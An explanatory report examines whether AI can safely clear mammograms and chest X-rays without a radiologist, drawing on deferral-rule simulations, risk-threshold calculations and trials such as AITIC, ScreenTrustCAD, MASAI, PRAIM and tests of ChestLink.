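In these tests, mammograms that CoDoC handed over went through ordinary double reading. The setting that reduced false alarms cut human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7 without reducing the number of cancers detected. The published 25% cut in false alarms looks slightly high, since the specificities imply about 20%.

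The other setting is harder to judge. It found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as no worse than double reading's, but their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, which is more than double reading's entire false alarm rate of 3.9%.

They also tested a version that sent mammograms to a single radiologist, and report that it beat double reading with 15% of one reader's workload. At that setting, it found 64.4% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it would have missed about 13 more cancers.

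In New York, CoDoC worked with a different AI and matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% with about half the readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered CoDoC's sensitivity by about three percentage points.

When the researchers tested CoDoC in Bangladesh with five commercial products that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false alarms for three of them but did not help the two most accurate. The researchers then fitted the deferral rule to the test cases themselves. This is not a fair test, but it shows the best that any rule based on the AI's score could do, and there was still almost no improvement. A deferral rule can improve accuracy only if radiologists are more accurate than the AI on scans with certain scores.

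All of these results come from simulations using old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), two of CoDoC's developers, called the research "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. They released the code and said they were evaluating the system with outside partners.

### Decision referral in German screening

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) use two thresholds for the AI's score. The AI clears mammograms that score below the lower threshold. A radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's result, but if they are about to clear a mammogram that scored above the upper threshold, a warning called the safety net appears. Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

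They developed and tested the system using about 1.2 million mammography examinations from eight German screening sites. The AI had never seen data from two of the sites, where the results were:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI performed worse than a radiologist overall, but it was more accurate than radiologists on scans where its confidence was high. Dividing the scans between the AI and radiologists therefore gave better results than using either alone. The AI also cleared 63% of the normal mammograms.

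These figures overstate how well both the radiologists and the AI detect cancer, because the study included only cancers that screening had found. It left out any cancer that both radiologists missed and the AI would also have cleared. The study also used a single radiologist as the comparison, whereas German screening uses two.

In practice, radiologists would receive a pre-filled normal report for each mammogram the AI cleared, and could change it. The simulation assumed that they accepted every such report and every warning, so its results show what the AI's decisions would achieve if nobody overruled them.

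Since CoDoC, decision referral has moved closer to autonomous use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI in routine German screening, and Vara's 2026 certificate allows its system to clear normal mammograms on its own. According to Ramesh and colleagues, a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading.

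### When is a scan safe to leave unread?

The rule for combining an AI's and a doctor's readings determines which mistakes they make. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated two such rules for chest X-rays. Counting a finding if either the AI or an emergency physician reported it gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Counting it only if both reported it gave a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 99.5%. The paper argues that the choice should depend on the harm each kind of error does, and the same reasoning can be used to set a threshold for clearing scans.

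Take one mammogram and let:

- p be the probability that the woman has cancer, given the AI's score
- s be the chance that a radiologist would catch the cancer
- H be the harm of missing it
- f be the chance that a radiologist would recall her if she were healthy
- F be the harm of that false alarm
- k be the cost of the reading

A reading prevents p × s × H of harm on average. It also causes (1 − p) × f × F of harm through false alarms, and it costs k. The radiologist should leave the scan unread when the reading would do less good than it costs:

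p × s × H < (1 − p) × f × F + k

Solving for p gives the clearing threshold:

p < (f × F + k) / (s × H + f × F)

For example, suppose s is 0.7, H is 1,000, f is 0.03, F is 5 and k is 0.1. If a reading costs $10, a false alarm counts as $500 and a missed cancer as $100,000. The threshold is then 0.25 / 700.15, or about 0.36 cancers per 1,000 scans (one in 2,800). This is about a twentieth of the average risk in a programme where seven women in 1,000 have cancer.

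| Change to the example | Threshold, in cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| A missed cancer does twice as much harm | 0.18 |
| Radiologists catch half as many of the cancers | 0.71 |
| Radiologists raise half as many false alarms | 0.25 |
| Readings are free | 0.21 |

If the harm of missing a cancer doubles, the risk threshold for sending a scan to a radiologist halves. Even if readings were free, the scans with the lowest risk would be better left unread, because a radiologist would recall too many healthy women for each cancer found.

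The example treats a missed cancer as equal to 200 false alarms. If a miss equaled only ten, the threshold would rise to about seven per 1,000, and reading even an average mammogram would barely be worthwhile. Anyone who supports screening at these costs has to consider a miss worse than ten false alarms.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, are stricter and would keep human oversight for all high-risk tasks, because a person may catch a rare but very harmful error. The formula includes that harm as H, and raising H lowers the threshold, but never to zero. Their argument is stronger if nobody can estimate p well enough to trust the formula.

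### The average can hide risky scans

A hospital should apply the threshold to the riskiest scans it clears, not just to the average, as the German results show. Leibig and colleagues tried several clearing settings, each defined by the share of cancers in their development data that fell below the lower threshold. The table combines these shares with the share of normal mammograms cleared at the two new sites, assuming seven in 1,000 women have cancer. The last two columns are rough estimates of cancers per 1,000 scans.

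| Cancers the AI clears | Normal mammograms it clears | Risk in all cleared scans | Risk in the scans this setting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.5% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3% | 63.0% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 73.8% | 0.48 | 1.30 |

The average risk at the researchers' main setting (middle row) is within the 0.36 threshold. But the scans it includes that the strictest setting leaves out carry about twice the threshold risk, so a radiologist should probably read them. If a missed cancer does twice as much harm as assumed, only the strictest setting has a low enough average risk.

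The safety net doesn't change this, because a programme can have it and still clear fewer scans. With the same safety net, moving from the middle setting to the strictest raised sensitivity from 89.8% to 91.0% and lowered specificity from 94.3% to 93.3%.

Such low risks are also hard to confirm. A programme would have to follow about 8,400 cleared women and find no cancer in any of them to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.36 per 1,000. If some had cancer, the programme would have to follow many more women.

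### When the score is wrong

The formula requires a probability, but an AI's score may not be one. More or fewer than one in 100 women with a score of 0.01 may have cancer, so somebody has to check how often past patients with each score had cancer.

The meaning of a score also depends on how common cancer is among the patients. Suppose a score corresponds to 0.3 cancers per 1,000 in a screening programme where seven women in 1,000 have cancer. In a clinic where 70 in 1,000 have it, the same score would correspond to about 3.2 per 1,000, nine times the threshold.

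Some groups of patients may need a human reader more than others. In the English data, CoDoC's underlying AI raised more false alarms than radiologists did for women over 70. CoDoC referred more of these women's mammograms to radiologists, although it wasn't given their ages, and recovered much of the lost specificity. It could do this only because the AI's scores differed for these women. If older women had received the same scores as younger ones but with more errors, CoDoC would have referred both groups at the same rate.

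The same limit makes confident errors dangerous. Software can give an unfamiliar image a very low score, and a rule based only on the score will then clear it. Radiologists in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* complained that AI flags the after-effects of surgery and radiotherapy as possible cancer. Those false alarms waste time, but a radiologist still sees the scan. If the AI confidently classified an unusual cancer as normal, no radiologist would see it.

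### Images the software should refuse

One protection is to check whether an image is suitable before the AI scores it. BoneXpert, for instance, rejects X-rays on which it can't rate enough bones. Mammogram software could send an examination to a radiologist instead of scoring it if a view is missing, an image is blurred or the scanner is unfamiliar.

The evidence for a product suggests which scans it should leave to a radiologist. Leibig and colleagues studied women aged 50 to 70, each with four standard views, and excluded from their tests the 12.3% of examinations from less common makes of scanner. A programme that relied on their results would have little basis for clearing a mammogram from a 45-year-old or from a scanner they hadn't tested. The programme could also use medical records to send women who had had breast surgery straight to a radiologist.

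If the system refers too many scans, it won't save any work, but even a strict check will miss some that need a radiologist. For example, a rare tumour can appear on a sharp image from an approved scanner, and no test of image quality will detect it.

### The scans that remain

Dividing the work also changes the radiologist's job, because cancer is more common among the scans left to read. If the AI clears mammograms at the German study's main setting, radiologists read the scans of about 3,740 of every 10,000 women screened, and those scans include 68 of the 70 cancers. The cancer rate on the radiologists' worklist rises from 7 to 18 per 1,000.

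When cancers are more common among the scans they read, radiologists might find more of them but also recall more healthy women. The effect of a rise to 18 cancers per 1,000 scans is probably much smaller than in experiments where half the mammograms showed cancer, but even a modest effect could cancel the reduction in false alarms from letting the AI clear some scans. Suppose radiologists used to raise 298 false alarms, 48 of them on scans that the AI now clears. If they become a fifth more willing to recall the remaining women, the other 250 false alarms become 300.

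If the AI also handled the obvious cancers, the cancer rate among the remaining scans might hardly change. Leibig and colleagues found that the rate was close to its usual level among the mammograms between their two thresholds. Radiologists would have few obvious cancers or obviously normal scans to read. They would also know that the AI had classified every scan on their list as uncertain, which might affect their judgement even if they never saw its scores.

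Harder scans take longer to read, so an AI that clears the easier ones saves a smaller share of reading time than the share of scans it clears. If the AI clears 63% of scans, which would have taken 20 seconds each, and the rest take a minute each, radiologists save only 36% of their reading time. They would also lose the quick, normal scans that give them a break between difficult ones.

The evaluations of CoDoC and decision referral reused decisions that radiologists had made while working through a full list of scans. Their results therefore depend on the assumption that radiologists would read the scans left to them as they had before, and only a trial in a working programme can test that.

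## Can AI safely clear mammograms without a radiologist?

The most direct evidence comes from AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They compared two ways of reading the mammograms of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI cleared nearly two-thirds of the mammograms and helped radiologists read the rest. The programme found more cancers with the second method because of the AI's help with the mammograms that radiologists still read, but it missed 11 cancers by leaving the others unread.

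### Two strategies for every woman

The women were aged 50 to 71 and attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. The trial excluded women with breast implants or signs of cancer, according to its registry record, Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Under the AI strategy, a commercial product called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and reported those scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with its help. The results below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, except for the numbers of women recalled, which are estimated from the published rates.

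| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | About 1,500 (4.8%) | About 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

With AI, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. For detection and recall, the researchers used non-inferiority tests, which check whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, here 5% of the standard rate. Detection passed easily and was significantly higher with AI, but recall failed because it rose by 14.8%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall also achieved non-inferiority, but that can't be right, because the rise was almost three times the margin.

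Córdoba's way of handling disagreements between readers may have contributed to the extra recalls. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the programme has no arbitration and recalls a woman for tests if either reader wants to see her. A false alarm that the AI prompts in one reader therefore leads to a recall even if the other reader disagrees.

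Two radiologists read every woman's mammogram in the trial, as is standard, so they could still find any cancer the AI missed. The researchers could therefore estimate the risk of leaving mammograms unread by radiologists without exposing anyone to it.

However, AITIC can't compare the two strategies' rates of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Doctors treated the cancers that either strategy found, so nobody will know which of those would have caused symptoms before the next screening. Both strategies will have missed any interval cancers that do appear.

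### Where the extra cancers came from

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were on mammograms that the AI had cleared, and most of the 11 were subtle. The other 13 were on mammograms that two radiologists had read with the AI's help and passed as normal.

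These figures make it possible to separate the effect of clearing mammograms from the effect of helping radiologists.

| Mammograms | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by the AI strategy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,917 that the AI cleared | 11 | 0 | −11 |
| 11,384 that radiologists read with AI | 187 | 228 | +41 |
| All 31,301 | 198 | 228 | +30 |

If the AI had cleared the same mammograms and radiologists had read the rest without its help, they would have found about 187 cancers. That is 5.6% fewer than standard reading found, which is outside the trial's margin. If radiologists had used AI on the high-scoring mammograms and read the others as before, they would have found about 239. A programme can therefore use AI to help radiologists and still have them read every mammogram.

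Clearing saved radiologists 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. At $10 a reading, finding each of those cancers would have cost about $36,000, not counting the false alarms those readings would have caused. Many programmes would pay that, but one with too few radiologists to read its mammograms on time might find more cancers by using its radiologists' time elsewhere.

The gain of 41 cancers is harder to interpret, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks and also knew that it had already removed the low-risk mammograms. They found cancer in one in 50 of the remaining mammograms, compared with one in 158 under standard reading, and people search differently when cancers are more common. Some differences between the strategies are also ordinary variation, since two double readings of the same mammograms would never agree completely.

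The extra recalls must also have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI, because nobody whose mammogram the AI cleared was recalled.

### Ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis

About 45% of the women had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered, three-dimensional image of the breast. The AI performed quite differently on the two types of scan. The last three rows are estimates.

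| | Ordinary mammograms | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Share that the AI cleared | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Cancers among those it cleared | 2 | 9 |
| Cancers per 1,000 cleared | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Change in cancers found | +28 | +2 |
| Change in women recalled | +225 | Little or none |

On ordinary mammograms, AI clearing missed very few cancers, while the AI's help to radiologists greatly increased detection and accounted for nearly all the extra recalls. On tomosynthesis, clearing missed nine cancers and the AI's help found just enough extra cancers to offset them, so overall detection appeared stable despite those misses.

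Eleven cancers are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a split this uneven would be unusual if the two risks were equal. One possible reason is that radiologists see more on tomosynthesis, so skipping their reading misses more cancers. The software may also be worse at reading tomosynthesis. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a test on past scans in which a closely related version of Transpara caused significantly more recalls and false alarms on tomosynthesis than radiologists did.

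*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary co-written by Chae (2026), discusses a more encouraging study from Norway. The Norwegian researchers estimated from 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations that AI could remove about 70% of human readings while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The nine cancers in Córdoba were probably closer to a tenth of those that standard reading found on tomosynthesis.

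Radiologists miss cancers on these scans too. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers, all of which radiologists had passed as normal. An AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11, and had apparently given the other 19 low scores. Even in hindsight, reviewers could see no sign of cancer in 19 of the 46, so keeping a radiologist in the loop would not have saved those women from a late diagnosis.

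### AI in place of both readers

An earlier trial in Stockholm, ScreenTrustCAD, estimated what would happen if AI replaced both radiologists who first read each mammogram. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, studied 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram without knowing the others' decisions. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists held a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman. Lunit, the South Korean company that made the AI, helped fund the trial.

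Because the researchers recorded who had flagged each mammogram, they could work out the result for different combinations of readers.

| First readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

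AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. If the AI had been the only reader, no radiologist would have looked at the 52,419 mammograms it didn't flag (94% of the total). Radiologists found 23 cancers among those mammograms, while the AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed.

This counted as non-inferior, but Dembrower and colleagues had allowed AI to find up to 15% fewer cancers. They chose that margin because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study were 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. Their results are compatible with AI alone finding between 7% fewer and 4% more cancers, so AI alone would not have met the stricter 5% margin used in Córdoba.

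The name "AI alone" is slightly misleading, since two radiologists still discussed every mammogram that the AI flagged. Dembrower and colleagues say that any programme considering AI-only reading would first have to account for earlier mammograms and clinical information such as current symptoms.

### Findings that only the AI flagged

Radiologists at the consensus meetings were much less willing to act on the AI's findings than on each other's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports an analysis of 54,991 of the women.

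| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled after the meeting | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, the meetings led to 46 recalls, and ten of those women had cancer. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, there were 142 recalls, and about five of those women had cancer. Cancer was more common among women recalled after an AI flag partly because participants in the meetings recalled only the most convincing AI findings, but they may also have dismissed real cancers. The researchers planned to look for these among later interval cancers.

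The people at the meeting could see the AI's score and its marks. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, they also knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made people at the meeting more likely to dismiss the finding, and that the trial therefore probably underestimated how many cancers AI alone would detect.

The same influence may have exaggerated the fall in recalls. If AI had replaced both readers, nobody would have read the mammograms before the meeting, and the radiologists there would have had less reason to dismiss what the AI flagged. They would probably have recalled more than 861 women. The trial's figures for AI alone therefore depend partly on human readings that an AI-only programme wouldn't have.

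Consensus meetings could still help a programme like Córdoba's. In Stockholm, AI and one radiologist flagged 21% more mammograms than two radiologists, but led to 4% fewer recalls after the meetings.

### MASAI tested one radiologist against two

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, a larger Swedish trial that people often cite as evidence that AI can read mammograms alone. AI scored the mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

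MASAI has a major advantage over the trials in Córdoba and Stockholm because it assigned women at random to one strategy or the other, so it could compare interval cancers between the two groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the first randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to be completed.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it, and they had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

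The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women. An 18% increase is within the trial's 20% margin, so the trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't prove that it is better.

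For most women, one radiologist with AI can safely replace two without it. Removing that radiologist too is different, because a single reader can still notice a cancer that the AI gave a low score. We can't tell from MASAI's main results how often that happened.

### What radiologists found on "normal" mammograms in Germany

The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, does provide that number, though it too kept radiologists in the loop. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites that had Vara's decision referral software, which provides "normal" tags and safety net warnings. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose case by case whether to use the AI.

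That freedom made the groups hard to compare. Some radiologists used the AI's viewer for mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. Before the researchers corrected for this, recall was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After the correction, recall was slightly lower with AI, and detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The correction seems careful, and the result held up in several checks, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

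The AI tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women anyway and found 45 cancers, or one for every 68 women recalled. Across the whole study, they found one cancer for about every seven women recalled. This is a strong argument for clearing such mammograms without a radiologist, since reading them causes many false alarms for each cancer found.

The count of 45 may underestimate how many cancers radiologists could have found on mammograms tagged normal, because the tag may make them look less carefully. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 of these mammograms when at least one of the two readers used the AI's viewer, and 0.23 when neither did. Those using the AI also typically spent 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, compared with 30 on those without a tag or warning. The difference in cancers found could instead be due to chance or to how radiologists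 chose their cases.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recall would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5%. In Germany, as in Córdoba, the gain in detection comes from AI's help with the remaining mammograms. The warnings alone led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Clearing the tagged mammograms unread would account for most of the drop in recalls but would miss a few cancers.

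The three studies that counted cancers on mammograms an AI would have cleared gave quite different results.

| Study and type of scan | Share that AI would clear | Cancers radiologists found per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, neither radiologist using AI | 53% | 0.23 |
| AITIC, ordinary mammograms | 62% | 0.2 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | 66% | 1.0 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone | 94% | 0.44 |

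Under the assumptions in the earlier example of a clearing threshold, reading scans is worthwhile if it finds more than about 0.25 cancers per 1,000, or 0.35 if two radiologists read each scan. By that standard, AI could clear the ordinary mammograms in Córdoba and Germany, but the standard would rule out clearing the tomosynthesis scans, or clearing nearly all scans as in Stockholm. But the figure for ordinary mammograms in Córdoba is based on only two cancers, and different assumptions about the harm of a missed cancer would change the threshold.

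### Simulations on past mammograms

In 2020, before these studies, a team led by Dembrower simulated a "no radiologist" stream using old mammograms from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. According to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, the team concluded that AI could halve radiologists' work without missing any cancer they would have found.

A later Danish simulation used more than 249,000 mammograms. In one version, AI cleared the low-risk mammograms, recalled the women with high-risk ones and left the rest to radiologists. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* reports that this cut readings by 49.7% and slightly improved detection. Replacing only the second reader saved almost as much work but lowered sensitivity by 1.5%. This suggests that which human readings a programme removes matters as well as how many.

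Simulations can easily test many arrangements, but their results vary widely. One review cited in *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* found that AI could correctly set aside from 17% to 91% of normal mammograms. Simulations also can't fully show what happens when AI flags something that radiologists passed, because nobody called the woman back to check. A cancer may appear there two years later, but it is hard to know whether further tests would have found it at the time.

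*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms and counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. By this demanding measure, the first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7% and the AI's was 54.1%. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. These results support using the AI as a reader, but the study simulated replacing only the second radiologist, so it didn't estimate the effect of removing both.

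### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Detecting more cancers is good only if finding them early helps the women who have them. Some would never have caused symptoms, and finding these, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with ductal carcinoma in situ, because the abnormal cells do not always invade the surrounding tissue.

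In each study, a large share of the extra cancers were in situ. The MASAI figures are interim results for 80,033 women and come from *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The AITIC counts are estimates based on the published percentages.

| Study | Extra cancers found with AI | Of these, in situ | In situ share without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC | 30 | 14 | 20% |
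| MASAI, interim | 41 | 22 | 19% |
| PRAIM | 1.0 per 1,000 women | 0.6 per 1,000 women | 14% |

MASAI's final figures imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers than screening without it, but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining cancers, roughly 65, are a mixture of slower cancers that the next screening would have found and cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding the slower cancers two years early may save some women from harsher treatment. Results from the next round of screening would help show how large each group is.

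AITIC's AI strategy also produced about 190 more false alarms than standard reading, or six for each extra cancer found. That looks like a good trade if every extra cancer was worth finding. If only the invasive ones were, there were about 12 false alarms for each. A woman recalled in error has an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy, but many people would accept 12 false alarms to find one invasive cancer early.

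None of this counts against letting AI clear mammograms. The extra in situ cancers and extra recalls both come from helping radiologists see more. A programme that left low-risk mammograms unread without adding that help would have fewer of both, but it would also find fewer cancers overall.

### The missing trial

No study described here has left the mammograms that AI cleared unread and then followed the patients. To isolate the effect of leaving them unread, a trial would have to randomly assign patients to two groups, give radiologists AI's help in both, and skip the radiologist's reading of AI-cleared mammograms in only one.

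The 11 cancers in Córdoba amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them had become interval cancers, they would have raised a rate like that of MASAI's control group from 1.76 to 2.11 per 1,000. A trial would need about 250,000 women in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, almost five times as many as in each of MASAI's groups. It would need even more if some of the cancers went undetected until the next screening.

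England began a larger trial in November 2026, which is due to involve almost 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its stated purpose is to find out whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection, which is a different question from whether a radiologist can safely skip the mammograms that AI classifies as normal. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that the software won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

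## Can AI report chest X-rays on its own?

Software that clears chest X-rays is further along than software that clears mammograms. One product has held a European certificate since 2022, and a clinic in Lithuania uses it for most of its workplace health check X-rays. In Danish hospitals, where far more of the patients were ill, the same product could correctly clear only about one X-ray in 13.

Chest X-rays were an early target for AI because they are so common. Nash and colleagues report that they account for about 40% of all diagnostic imaging. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) notes that Finland, with about 5.5 million people, took some 700,000 in 2018. Many show nothing wrong, but nobody knows which ones until someone has read them, so a patient with lung cancer waits in the same queue as people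 who are well.

### What ChestLink does

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports X-rays that show no abnormality. It received its certificate in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. The certificate describes it as a "standalone" device for analysing and reporting chest X-rays, and was the first for a fully autonomous imaging AI, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*

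Oxipit's ChestLink issues reports on its own only for adults who stood upright for a frontal X-ray, and only when it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest, because ChestLink never reports disease on its own. Oxipit says it set this limit partly because radiologists differ in how they judge abnormal findings.

Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's old X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many it could clear. Oxipit says ChestLink may handle 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

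The fullest account of ChestLink in use, *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*, also comes from its maker, Oxipit. It describes Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Vilnius that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. ChestLink clears about 80% of the X-rays taken for workplace health checks, and the examining doctor can act on the result immediately. This has shortened patients' waits, but payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. The account includes no figure for how much disease the software missed.

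A clinic in Kaunas also uses ChestLink, which can report 40% of its healthy patients' X-rays, according to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*. Oxipit announced that the diagnostics company Unilabs chose the software in 2025 for its European network, starting in Portugal. A Norwegian health trust began a pilot the same year. The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, as AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports.

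### Tests of ChestLink

The best independent test used X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) had three chest radiologists label the X-rays, then compared ChestLink's results and the hospitals' original reports with those labels.

| | ChestLink | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
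| Abnormal X-rays recognised | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critical X-rays recognised | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

ChestLink correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the X-rays. Among outpatients, that share was 11.6%, according to RSNA (2023).

The table understates how well the radiologists did. ChestLink also flagged 309 normal X-rays, and software that flagged every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100%. Radiologists may also leave an old or trivial change out of a report, which a panel looking for any abnormality would count as a miss.

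For a patient who receives a normal report, the more useful figure is how often such reports are wrong. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink reported as normal, ten (one in 13) were abnormal, and only one of those was critical.

The Finnish test by Keski-Filppula and colleagues, one of whom worked for Oxipit, used 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu. Nearly half were normal, and ChestLink correctly cleared 36.4% of those, or 17.7% of all X-rays. The researchers counted nine misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint cloudy areas in the lungs and one small collection of fluid. They did not think any would have put a patient in immediate danger.

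AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger test, in which a team from Birmingham, England, ran ChestLink on 82,761 X-rays. ChestLink cleared 26.5% of the X-rays that clinicians had reported as normal. It also cleared 426 that they had reported as abnormal, and the team judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant.

### AI's misses can be more serious

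Plesner's team next asked whether software and radiologists make equally serious mistakes. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 patients. The tool was not designed to identify unremarkable X-rays, so its maker adapted it to give each X-ray one score, based on the most suspicious of 85 possible findings.

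In their original reports, radiologists had missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the software's threshold so that it also missed 158. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report.

| Seriousness of the miss | Software | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
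| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

A critical finding was one that would make the radiologist phone the referring doctor, check whether the doctor already knew, or call for follow-up imaging. The software missed nearly twice as many of these as the radiologists did, and this was the only statistically significant difference in the table. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner explains the difference by saying that radiologists probably interpret what they see in light of the patient's situation, which is information the software doesn't have.

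Software can therefore be more dangerous than radiologists even if it misses as few abnormal X-rays as they do. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to miss no more critical findings than the radiologists, who missed 14.

### Fewer misses mean fewer X-rays cleared

Raising sensitivity further leaves more normal X-rays in the queue. The same study tried three stricter settings. The numbers of misses are estimated from the published percentages.

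| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared, of 730 | Abnormal X-rays cleared, of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 |

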